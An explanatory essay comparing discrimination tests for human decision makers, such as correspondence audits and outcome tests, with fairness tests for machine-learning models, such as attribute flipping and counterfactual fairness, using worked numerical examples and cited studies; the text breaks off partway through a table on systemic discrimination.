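# Why comparing discrimination tests for machine-learning models with tests for human decision makers can mislead

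## What do tests for discrimination measure in people and in models?

Researchers, regulators and courts use tests for discrimination to find out whether a decision maker treats people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered one family of tests in the 1970s, when it sent matched pairs of people to ask about the same homes. The economist Gary Becker had already proposed another, based on the outcomes of decisions. If the Black borrowers a bank accepts repay more reliably than the white borrowers it accepts, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. Both methods were developed for human decisions, such as those of landlords and loan officers.

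Since the 2010s, researchers have run versions of the same tests on machine-learning models, programs that learn from past examples to predict something about a new case. The results are in the same units. Suppose recruiters call back one group 5 percentage points more often than another, and a screening model passes the first group 3 points more often. The model may discriminate less than the recruiters, but these two figures alone do not establish that.

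### Disparity and discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or common moral opinion rules out as a ground for unequal treatment. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions, scores or errors, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone has done wrong. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a disparity of 15 percentage points. The same disparity could arise because loan officers demand more of Black applicants, or because they apply the same standard to everyone and either incomes differ between the groups or the standard includes a condition that has little to do with repayment and that Black applicants are less likely to meet.

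Equal selection rates, like unequal ones, don't settle whether a decision maker discriminates. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. A company hires from two groups at the same rate, but it selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. It therefore hires more unqualified people from the second group, who do worse at the job, and so its own carelessness produces a poor track record for that group.

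Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of the protected attribute itself. Indirect discrimination means disadvantaging a group through a rule that does not mention the attribute and that lacks an adequate justification. The nearest categories in US law, disparate treatment and disparate impact, match these only loosely. For instance, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, but direct discrimination can be unintentional, as when a recruiter marks someone down because of race without meaning to.

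The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for certain better-paid jobs. Black workers were less likely to have one, and the company could not show that the jobs called for it. The court held that a rule that is neutral on its face can discriminate even without intent. US lenders have to avoid both kinds of discrimination when they use credit models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews in which practitioners complained that regulators had given no concrete guidance on how to test a model for disparities, leaving them unsure which measure would show a violation.

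A causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing influences another, helps distinguish the two kinds of discrimination. For Duke Power, one arrow would run from race to diploma, because of unequal schooling, and another from diploma to job. Together they form an indirect path. An arrow straight from race to job would be a direct path, representing a manager who preferred the white worker when two workers had the same diploma. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) links disparate treatment to direct discrimination in this causal sense, because the legal question in such cases is whether a similar person outside the protected group would have fared better. The graph does not show which indirect paths are acceptable. The court ruled against Duke Power's diploma requirement, but few people object when a hospital requires its surgeons to have medical degrees,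 which creates an indirect path of the same form.

Economists also divide discrimination by motive. Prejudice-based discrimination, which they usually call "taste-based", comes from disliking a group enough to give up good candidates to avoid its members. Statistical discrimination comes from using group membership to guess something the decision maker cannot observe, as when an employer passes over a woman because he expects women on average to take more leave. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give this division little weight for models, arguing that a model will have no prejudice unless somebody programs it in. That seems right about motive, but a model that learns from a prejudiced recruiter's past choices can copy their pattern and so produce a gap between groups without being prejudiced itself.

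### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Many models in this field produce a score *R*, which estimates the probability that a person has some property, such as being qualified for a job. A decision rule then accepts the person if *R* is at least a threshold *t*. The right *t* depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A threshold of one half keeps the total harm lowest when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally harmful, and it should be higher when wrong acceptances do more harm.

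Suppose a model screens 100 job applicants, and suppose somebody can find out afterwards which of them really were qualified.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "qualified" | 30 true positives | 10 false positives | 40 |
| Model predicts "not qualified" | 20 false negatives | 40 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The selection rate is 40%, because the model picks 40 of the 100. The base rate, the share of the group that actually has the property, is 50%. The remaining measures differ in whom they count:

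- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the model predicts to be qualified: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the model predicts to be unqualified: 20 of 50, or 40%.
- The predictive value is the share of people predicted to be qualified who really are: 30 of 40, or 75%.

The denominators of error rates are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is usually the share of people without the trait who are predicted to have it, which here is 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* words it as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait, which would give 10 of 40, or 25%. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In hiring, a positive prediction favors the applicant, so a false negative is a qualified applicant who is rejected. Models of loan default usually treat default as the positive case,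 so a false positive is a reliable borrower who is denied a loan.

Suppose a second group also has 100 applicants, but only 25 are qualified. If the model makes mistakes at the same rates as before, it accepts 15 of the 25 qualified people and 15 of the 75 unqualified ones. The selection rate is 30%, against 40% in the first group, and the predictive value is 50%, against 75%. The error rates are the same for both groups, but the ratio of their selection rates is 75%, below the four-fifths that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a rough guideline for disparate impact. The disparity reported for this model therefore depends on which of these measures is compared.

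Scores are calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. For example, if 70% of the men who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified, 70% of the women who score 0.7 do too. The table cannot show whether this holds, because it records each decision only as a yes or a no and leaves out the score. Most human decisions don't involve a score at all. A recruiter may feel that one candidate is a safer bet than another without giving either of them a number.

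A real employer also never sees the whole table. It hires the 40 people in the top row and later learns that 30 of them were good. It learns nothing about the other 60, so it can work out the predictive value but neither of the error rates. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision maker selected. It affects a model that screens applicants just as much as a manager who does. The problem largely goes away when a model automates a judgement about existing material, such as whether an online comment is harassment, because people can later check the comments that the model let through.

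### Four tests and their counterparts

In a correspondence audit, a researcher sends employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and counts the replies. The counterpart for a model is attribute flipping, in which the tester changes only the name or recorded sex in the input and compares the outputs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard most audits as tests of "blindness", that is, of whether the decision maker uses the protected attribute directly. A researcher can audit an employer without its cooperation, but cannot send one recruiter the same CV under two names without arousing suspicion. Someone testing a model needs a way to run it, but can then repeat the same input as often as the budget allows.

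A simpler method is to compare decision rates, such as the share of each group that gets the loan or the share of each group's drivers whom officers search. The corresponding condition for a model is demographic parity, which holds when every group has the same selection rate. Comparing rates requires the least access of these tests, but for the reasons above it is also the least useful for explaining why a gap exists.

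To look beyond a raw gap in decision rates between groups, researchers usually use regression with controls, which estimates how much of the gap remains among people who are alike in, say, income and credit history. The machine-learning version is conditional parity, which holds when selection rates are equal among people who share a chosen set of features. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call any comparison of decision rates, with or without such adjustments, a "benchmark test". Their main concern is information that the decision maker had and the researcher lacks.

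In peer review at scientific conferences, for example, an area chair often makes the final decision on a paper. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) argues that comparing acceptance rates for papers with equal reviewer scores from different groups of authors is not enough to test for discrimination, because the chair has also read the full reviews and the authors' reply, which may contain legitimate reasons that correlate with the group. A tester can in principle do better with a model, since a complete copy of the input contains all the information the model had about that case.

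Adding more controls can hide discrimination. If a researcher had compared only Duke Power workers who held diplomas, the disparity might well have disappeared, and the statistics would no longer have shown the discrimination that the court found. The same can happen when testing a model.

The outcome test, Becker's idea from the start of this section, compares how often decisions turn out well in each group, such as the share of searches that find contraband or the share of loans that borrowers repay. For a model, the equivalent test is whether predictive value is equal across groups. The test is attractive because the tester needs no controls and no list of what the decision maker knew. But the success rate is an average over everyone accepted, including people far above the threshold, so two groups can face the same threshold and still have different success rates because one has more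 members who clear it easily.

| Test of human decisions | Counterpart for a model | Access needed for people | Access needed for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence audit | Attribute flipping | A believable way to apply, and a record of the replies | A way to run the model on edited inputs |
| Comparison of decision rates | Demographic parity | Decisions and each person's group | Outputs and each person's group |
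| Regression with controls | Conditional parity | Decisions, groups and whatever anyone recorded of the facts the decision maker weighed | Outputs, groups and the features to hold equal, ideally the model's full inputs |
| Outcome test | Equal predictive value | Groups, and outcomes for the people accepted | Groups, and outcomes for the people the model predicts to have the property |

### The case for treating them alike

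Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that the same fairness criteria apply to algorithmic and other decisions, even though the mechanisms behind unfairness differ. On the moral question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that "algorithmic fairness" refers to debates about when the use of an algorithm is fair in the ordinary sense, not to a special kind of fairness. This is hard to dispute, because if a bank clerk may not hold Black applicants to a higher standard, the bank should not be able to escape the objection by using software that does the same.

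The formal definitions also apply to both people and models. Gaebler and Goel follow Becker and define discrimination as a double standard, in which the decision maker estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and applies a higher threshold *t* to one group than to the other. This definition applies equally to a loan officer and a credit model. In both cases it is narrower than the everyday idea, since a lender could apply one threshold to everybody and still ignore information that would have shown minority applicants to be creditworthy.

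*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) reviews the research on educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It finds that between 1966 and 1976 psychologists and statisticians wrote down much of what computer scientists would reinvent four decades later. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people who are equally likely to succeed at a job unequal chances of being hired. In 1971 Richard Darlington listed what is now called demographic parity and described it as "starkly simple". In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that qualified people should have the same chance of selection in every group, which amounts to equal false negative rates, and Robert Linn described equal predictive value without endorsing it. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute the overlap to a similarity in structure, in which a test question corresponds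 to a model's input and the total mark corresponds to its score.

It is less clear how far this history supports comparing models with human decision makers. A written exam already resembles an algorithm in that it has a recorded score and a known pass mark, and treats the same answers the same way every time. The overlap shows that the mathematics of exams fits models, but not whether an interviewer's impression works enough like an exam mark for the same number to mean the same thing. The earlier research also ended without agreement. Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of work had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

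Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan qualify their claim by noting that some criteria matter more often for one kind of decision, human or algorithmic, than for the other. Decisions made on a whim are mainly a concern with people, since software applies the same procedure to everyone. They also say that tests of blindness are less common for algorithms, because developers generally leave the protected attribute out of the data and because leaving it out does little good when other features carry the same information. This is truer of models that use tabular data than of language models, which read whole documents, including names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites one study that ran roughly 361,000 résumés with randomized identities through language models, so tests of blindness are being used again, on a larger scale than any audit of employers could reach.

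The results of even a very large test depend on how it was set up. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports an audit of five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list, and the paper concludes that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it used. A model's results also depend on choices made by whoever built it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues recommend that investigators examine the outcome a firm chose to predict, the predictors it considered and the sample it trained on. A recruiter's judgement also has a history, but there is no file of it to examine. A 5-point gap can therefore support different conclusions about a recruiter and a model, even when it is calculated with the same formula.

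## What does changing only a name reveal about an employer, and about a scoring model?

Recruiters often can't state the rule behind their decisions, so researchers test for the effect of race with an experiment called a correspondence audit. They write equally qualified applications from fictitious applicants and assign the names at random.

If the better-written CV always carried the white name, a gap in replies could reflect the writing rather than the name. Researchers therefore assign the names at random, so that other differences between the CVs are balanced across the two groups on average.

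Researchers in Britain were running such tests on employers around 1970. In the United States around 1990, the Urban Institute, a research organization, sent pairs of trained testers to job interviews. But no two people are alike in everything an interviewer might notice. The Urban Institute's trainers had also told the testers about discrimination, so some may have acted as if they expected it.

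### Cars, callbacks and large companies

*Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ayres and Siegelman, 1995) describes an influential in-person audit in which 38 testers bargained at 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership and bargained for the same model. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. All were between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and told the dealer they had their own financing. They followed a memorized script that fixed their counteroffers, starting from an estimate of the dealer's cost. Nobody told the testers that the study was about discrimination.

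The dealers' final offers to white men would have earned them an average profit of $564. Compared with those offers, final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men, about $410 higher for Black women, and $92 higher for white women, though the difference for white women could easily be chance. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received, before any bargaining, was lower than the other tester's final offer.

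The result for Black men rests on five testers and 40 visits. Ayres and Siegelman found few signs that individual testers bargained differently, but acknowledge they could not check for differences that went along with race or sex. Black testers did no better with Black salespeople or at minority-owned dealerships, which counts against simple dislike as the dealers' motive. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with 9% of the white men and 29% of the other testers, perhaps because they expected white men to know that the price was negotiable. Ayres and Siegelman lean towards statistical discrimination, in which dealers use race and sex to guess how much a buyer will pay, but they conclude that the data do not strongly support any single theory.

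With written applications, researchers can send the same résumé under a Black-sounding or a white-sounding name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They picked names that were far more common among one race than the other in Massachusetts birth records, and dropped those that people in a street survey did not link to the expected race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name.

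Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms, is roughly the effect of eight more years of experience. But 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. About 8.4% of employers favored applicants with white-sounding names and 3.5% favored those with Black-sounding names, and with at most four résumés per employer, some of those differences must be due to chance. The experiment measures an average over part of the job market, so it can't establish whether a particular firm discriminates.

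To measure discrimination at individual companies, researchers have to apply to each company many times. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported on 83,643 applications to 108 large firms. The researchers aimed for 125 entry-level openings per firm, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications to each opening.

Their average gap varies slightly with the method and the sample. Firms contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names within 30 days, a raw difference of 2.0 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 2.1 comes from a regression that adjusts for other features of the applications. For the 72 firms sampled in all five rounds, the gap is 2.2. Each of these gaps is about 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing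 for Application Tracking Systems*, write that the study covered thousands of employers, but it covered 108 firms and about 11,000 job openings.

The gap at these large firms is about two-thirds as large as the one in Boston and Chicago in percentage points, but less than a fifth as large in relative terms, because the large firms replied much more often. Whether a model appears to discriminate less than "employers" do can therefore depend on the study and scale chosen for the comparison.

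The gaps also varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should wrongly include about one. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some firms favored men and others favored women, so an average of zero across many employers does not show that each of them ignores sex.

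### What the gap identifies

Because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names at random, the gap in callbacks estimates the average effect of a name on employers' first response to applicants like the fictitious ones in the study. They observed callbacks, not job offers or pay, and could not study employers who hire through acquaintances. They also assigned addresses at random, so the racial gap excludes any disadvantage Black applicants face because of where they live. Employers did respond to addresses, with callbacks about half a percentage point higher when the share of college graduates in the neighborhood was 10 points higher. This kind of audit tests for direct discrimination and, by design, leaves out most indirect discrimination.

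Changing only the name doesn't show why an employer discriminates. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could be chance. They argue that neither prejudice nor the usual forms of statistical discrimination explain this well, and suggest that some recruiters may stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name.

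One objection is that employers might have been reacting to class, which names signal as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts, 92% of those with the experiment's white names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of those with its Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan replied that, if class explained the results, names with better-educated mothers should do better within each race. The correlation was negative in all four groups of names, though never strong enough to rule out chance. With only nine names in each group and about 70 applications for each male name, this check could have missed a real effect. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and many more applications, and they could not detect differences between names of the same race and sex either.

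Class may explain part of the gap, but an employer who assumes an applicant is poor because of her Black-sounding name, and rejects her for that reason, has still treated her worse because of her name.

### Unequal variance

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993, which applies even if employers believe that the two groups are equally good on average. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* formalized it in 2012 and proposed a correction.

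A CV shows part of an applicant's quality and leaves the rest uncertain. If the CV is weak, only someone with unusually good hidden qualities is worth an interview, and a group whose hidden qualities vary more contains more such people. If the CV is strong, only unusually bad hidden qualities would rule the applicant out, and the more variable group contains more of those too. In Neumark's model, with the notation slightly changed, the chance of a callback is

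Φ((*q* + *g* − *t*) / *s*)

Here *q* is the quality visible on the CV and *t* is the employer's threshold. The discriminatory penalty *g* is zero for white applicants and negative for Black applicants if the employer discriminates. The standard deviation of hidden quality is *s*, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose *s* is 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants.

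| Quality of the CVs | Penalty for Black applicants | White callback rate | Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the threshold | None | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| 1 above the threshold | None | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| 1 above the threshold | 0.2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

With no penalty, weak CVs produce a gap against Black applicants and strong CVs produce one in their favor. With a real penalty of 0.2, strong CVs produce no gap. Some economists have thought it more plausible that hidden quality varies more among Black applicants, which would reverse the direction of the bias.

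This objection undermines attempts to infer from the size of the callback gap how large the penalty is, or even whether there is one. It does not overturn the finding that names affect callbacks. An employer who treats identical CVs differently because of a belief about how much each group varies is still using race.

Neumark's correction requires CVs of varying quality. Suppose a year of experience adds the same amount to *q* for everyone. Its effect on callbacks still depends on *s*, because the formula divides by *s*. If that year moves the value in the brackets by 0.10 for white applicants and by 0.125 for Black applicants, then *s* for Black applicants must be 0.8 times its value for white applicants. Knowing this ratio, the researcher can estimate the penalty separately.

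The correction's weak point is its assumption that experience adds the same amount for everyone. If recruiters stop reading at a Black-sounding name, experience will have less effect for Black applicants, and the correction will wrongly treat this as a larger spread of hidden quality. Researchers can partly test the assumption by checking whether several qualifications imply the same ratio. However, a recruiter who skips the whole CV reduces the effect of every qualification together, so this check might not reveal the problem.

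*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to the ten existing studies with suitable data. The findings of the four housing studies were robust to the correction. In the six labor-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A loss of significance is weak evidence that discrimination is absent, because the correction estimates an additional quantity from the same data. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a callback gap as a precise measure of an employer's double standard.

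### A scoring model with no race input

We can run the same test on a conventional scoring model, which adds up points from a few columns of a table. This one has two inputs, experience and postcode. It starts at 20%, adds 5 percentage points for each year of experience and 10 for living in postcode A, and outputs the total as the applicant's chance of doing the job well. White applicants have six years of experience on average, and 80% of them live in A. Black applicants average five years, and 30% live in A.

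| Part of the average score | White applicants | Black applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Experience | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Postcode | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 48 | 10 |

A tester changes an applicant's recorded race from Black to white. No applicant's score changes, because the model doesn't use race. Yet the average scores of Black and white applicants differ by 10 points. Changing the recorded race would also have no effect if the postcodes the model uses had no bearing on the job, or if the developer had chosen to use them to keep Black applicants out.

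An employer who sees an applicant's name can react to it, so equal reply rates for Lakisha and Emily are evidence about the employer's conduct, with some margin of error. If a scoring model's inputs include neither name nor race, changing the name cannot affect the score. The difference is then zero, with no margin of error, and reflects the list of inputs. The test is still worth running if the vendor won't disclose that list, since it can check the claim that race is not on it.

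To learn more about this model, the tester has to change the postcode, which moves the score by 10 percentage points. An applicant with six years of experience scores 60% inside postcode A and 50% outside it, so at a threshold of 55% the postcode decides the outcome. Whether this is indirect discrimination depends on who lives in A and on whether living there has anything to do with the job, and the tester can't learn either by changing inputs. Name-change audits of employers can miss postcode effects too, since they would find no gap if a recruiter preferred applicants from A but ignored names.

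### Flipping an attribute that the model uses

Some models do take race or sex as an input, or read text that reveals it, as language models do. The flip can produce a meaningful result for these models. The variance objection is also weaker here, because it arises when researchers see only a yes or a no for CVs of one or two levels of quality. Someone testing a model can often read the score itself and repeat the comparison at every level of quality.

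The edited applicant may be a person who could hardly exist. If a tester changes a woman's recorded sex to male and leaves everything else alone, the model may receive a man with a degree from a women's college and a year of maternity leave. The training data will have contained almost nobody like this, so the output depends mostly on how the developer built the model. A model that adds up points will adjust his score for sex as it would anyone else's, while a model made of branching rules may put him in a category it formed from a few unrelated cases. Researchers who audit employers can avoid this problem by writing CVs that are plausible under either name.

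Another approach is to change the attribute's consequences along with it. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) give the example of a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It turns down Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12, but grants tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Compared with Mike, Clara seems to have no complaint. But if motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the better comparison. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not claim that either comparison is right, and there is a wider dispute over whether anyone can vary race or sex alone.

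Choosing Vincent requires an estimate of how much motherhood reduced Clara's publishing, and the result is only as good as that estimate. The comparison also wouldn't show that the committee considered Clara's sex, because it combines the effect of parenthood on publishing with the university's rule of counting papers. That combined effect may well be unfair, but it isn't the kind of unfairness that a name-change audit investigates.

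Researchers can easily lose this distinction when they apply the employer audit to software. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a model that ranks candidates by how closely their CVs match a job description. They had language models write CVs for 100 invented candidates and then add signals of sex, age, disability and other characteristics without changing the qualifications. They say that this design corresponds almost directly to counterfactual fairness, a criterion under which a decision should stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. But counterfactual fairness lets everything that the attribute influences change with it, so it requires a comparison with Vincent. Keeping qualifications fixed gives a comparison with Mike instead, and a ranking could pass one test and fail the other.

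In Yashwant and colleagues' illustration, the added demographic signals left scores and shortlists within the tolerances they had set. Two other measures, of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how good the ranking was, gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral baseline, which had no added demographic signal, so that warning cannot have been a sign of discrimination.

### Hiding the attribute

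A tester can also change what the decision maker sees without changing the applicants. *Testing discrimination in practice* distinguishes testing whether a decision maker is blind to an attribute from testing the effect of hiding it. For example, a journal editor can randomly choose which papers reviewers see with the authors' names, then compare how women's papers fare with and without names. The papers and authors are real, so nobody has to decide what a female author would be like as a man. The result helps the journal decide whether to hide names, but it does not show whether reviewers were reacting to sex or to something else that names convey, such as reputation.

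For a model, the equivalent is to delete the race column and train the model again. Suppose an earlier version of the hiring model gave 4 points for being white and 8 points for living in postcode A, along with the same 5 points per year of experience. The average gap between the groups was then 13 points, of which 5 came from experience, 4 from postcode and 4 from race. When the developer deletes race and retrains the model, the weight on postcode rises from 8 points to 10, because people in A are more often white and postcode now partly stands in for race. The gap falls to 10 points. Flipping race in the old model changed every score by 4 points, but deleting it narrows the gap by only 3. In real data, the difference between these two effects could be much larger, depending on how well the remaining inputs predict race.

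### Google's job advertisements

In all these cases the tester knows whose decision is being tested. Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta did not know this in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), an early audit of an automated system. They ran 1,000 automated browsers and randomly set half to "male" and half to "female" on Google's page for advertising preferences. The browsers visited job-search sites and then a news site, where the researchers recorded the advertisements. Google showed a coaching service's advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times.

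Because the researchers had assigned the sex setting at random, they could conclude that it caused the difference. They could not tell who was responsible, because they could not see the targeting choices, bids and predictions that led from the setting to the advertisements. The coaching service may have asked Google to show its advertisements to men. Google's software may have learned that men clicked on them more often. Or other advertisers may have outbid the coaching service to reach women.

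Audits of employers don't identify the exact cause either. Kline and colleagues cannot say which policy or recruiter inside a firm produced its results, but the firm is responsible for its own callbacks. A regulator who read the 2015 results, by contrast, would not have known whether to investigate Google, the coaching service or neither.

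## What does it mean to say that race or sex caused a decision?

When a recruiter reads a name on a CV, guesses the applicant's race and rejects her because of it, race affects the decision at one moment. Her schooling, address and work history were fixed before the recruiter opened the CV, so a researcher can swap the name without changing them.

Group membership can affect a model's score indirectly, even if the model's data doesn't record it. Race, for example, may have influenced which school an applicant attended, where she lives and who was willing to employ her, and those facts become the model's inputs. Race may also have influenced whom earlier managers hired and promoted, and the model may have learned from records of their decisions.

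Both routes exist for recruiters too. The CVs they read reflect earlier discrimination, and their idea of a good applicant may too. A name-change audit measures only the last step of this process.

### Three rules with the same gap

Suppose a company gives each job applicant a score. The men average six years of experience and the women four, and the only reason for the difference is that employers in the industry used to refuse to hire women. The table gives three rules the company might use, whether a manager or a program applies them. The effects are the average number of points that women lose.

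| Rule | Men's average score | Women's average score | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty rule: 16 points, minus 2 for women | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Experience rule: 10 points, plus 1 per year | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed rule: 7 points, plus 1.5 per year, plus 1 for women | 16 | 14 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The direct effect is the change in score when an applicant's sex changes and her experience stays the same. The indirect effect is the change when her recorded sex stays the same and her experience changes by the two years that exclusion cost women. The total effect is the change when both happen together. If a rule gives *b* points per year of experience and takes *d* points from women, the total effect is

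2*b* + *d*

An observer who knows only that the gap is 2 points can't tell how much weight the company gives to sex and how much to experience. The gap could come from a company that penalizes women, one that ignores sex, or one that gives women a small bonus but puts a lot of weight on experience.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that a raw gap between groups can exist with no direct effect, or with no indirect effect. Its example is a simplified version of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in which men are 14 percentage points more likely to get in. In one version, men are 20 points more likely to apply to a science department, and science applicants are 70 points more likely to be admitted, which accounts for the whole gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the other, the department makes no difference and the university favors men by 14 points. At the real Berkeley in the 1970s,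 women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did about as well as men or slightly better.

A gap between groups can also include a part that group membership did not cause. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a risk score in Broward County, Florida, that classified non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Some of that difference could arise because the groups differ in age, and a person's race does not cause their age.

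In the hiring example, an observer who also knew each applicant's experience could tell the rules apart, because scores would not rise with experience under the penalty rule. But *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves that even complete statistics on groups, features, outcomes and predictions can leave the question open. It constructs two causal stories that produce identical data. In one, the best predictor uses a single feature that people have agreed to accept as a legitimate influence, as many accept the choice of department at Berkeley. In the other, the predictor uses group membership itself and a different feature, and the two always add up to the accepted feature's value.

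The proof depends on this exact match between variables, which statisticians often assume does not occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such matches arise naturally when people design predictors. The result is most serious for someone who has only records of past decisions, whether people or software made them. Someone who can run the model can find the direct effect by attribute flipping, but flipping won't show how the inputs came to differ between groups.

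The direct effect is also not always a single number. Suppose a rule starts at 10 points and adds 1 point per year of experience for men but only half a point for women. Women score 3 points less than men when both have six years of experience, and 2 points less when both have four. Researchers call the effect at one chosen level of experience a controlled direct effect. A natural direct effect leaves people's experience as it is and changes only their sex. People seem to make decisions this way too, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

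### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the criterion of the same name. It applies the total effect to individuals, because changing a person's group in the counterfactual also changes everything that group membership influences.

For a woman with five years of experience, the calculation has three steps. The first is to infer that something about her, perhaps persistence, is worth an extra year, because she has one year more than the average woman. The second is to change her sex to male. The third is to work out the rest of her record from that trait and the new sex, which gives a man with seven years, one more than the average man. The experience rule gives her 15 points and her male counterpart 17, so it is not counterfactually fair, even though it ignores sex.

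One rule that satisfies counterfactual fairness gives 10 points, plus 1 per year, plus 2 for women. The woman, with five years, now gets 17 points, the same as the man with seven. But a tester who changed only the recorded sex on her application would find that her score fell from 17 to 15, and would report a preference for women. Using the protected attribute can therefore make a model satisfy counterfactual fairness but fail a name-change test.

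Kusner and colleagues give an example in which using race seems clearly right. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. If the insurer's model also includes the driver's race, it can adjust for the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression. In a simple linear model, ordinary regression on both race and car color does this automatically.

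The criterion is more controversial when the groups differ in the outcome. Suppose prejudiced employers have left one group with less steady work, so its members default on loans more often. A model that predicted every default perfectly would not be counterfactually fair, because group membership is one of the causes of default. Kusner and colleagues accept this and would base the lending decision on factors that group membership does not influence. A lender could object that this makes it bear the cost of employers' prejudice, and a borrower who receives a loan she can't repay may not be better off.

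If nothing else connects group membership with the inputs, a counterfactually fair model must also give both groups the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same selection rate at any threshold. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) states this conclusion in its title. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) points out another limit, that constraining a predictor addresses injustice in the world only indirectly. For example, the rule that gives women 2 extra points does not give them back their two years of work.

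### What economists call systemic discrimination

Economists have mostly measured direct discrimination, comparing people who look the same to the decision maker apart from their group. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) add two concepts in *Systemic Discrimination*. Total discrimination is any difference in the treatment of equally qualified people from different groups. Systemic discrimination is the difference that would remain among equally qualified people if the decision maker applied the same rule to both groups.

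The amount of discrimination then depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues say that researchers have to choose. If it means having the same experience today, the experience rule involves no discrimination. If it means having had the same ability on entering the industry, and men and women were equally able then, women lose 2 points, all through systemic discrimination. At one extreme, researchers can treat people as equally qualified only if everything the decision maker sees about them is the same, which leaves only direct discrimination. At the other, they can treat everybody as equally qualified, which makes the whole raw gap discrimination.

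Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice with an invented cancer-screening case in which a nurse records a patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend a test.

| What the economist holds equal | Who is less likely to get a recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file the doctor sees | White patients, slightly | The doctor partly corrects for bias in the nurse's notes |
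| What the patient tells the nurse | Black patients, slightly | The nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms |
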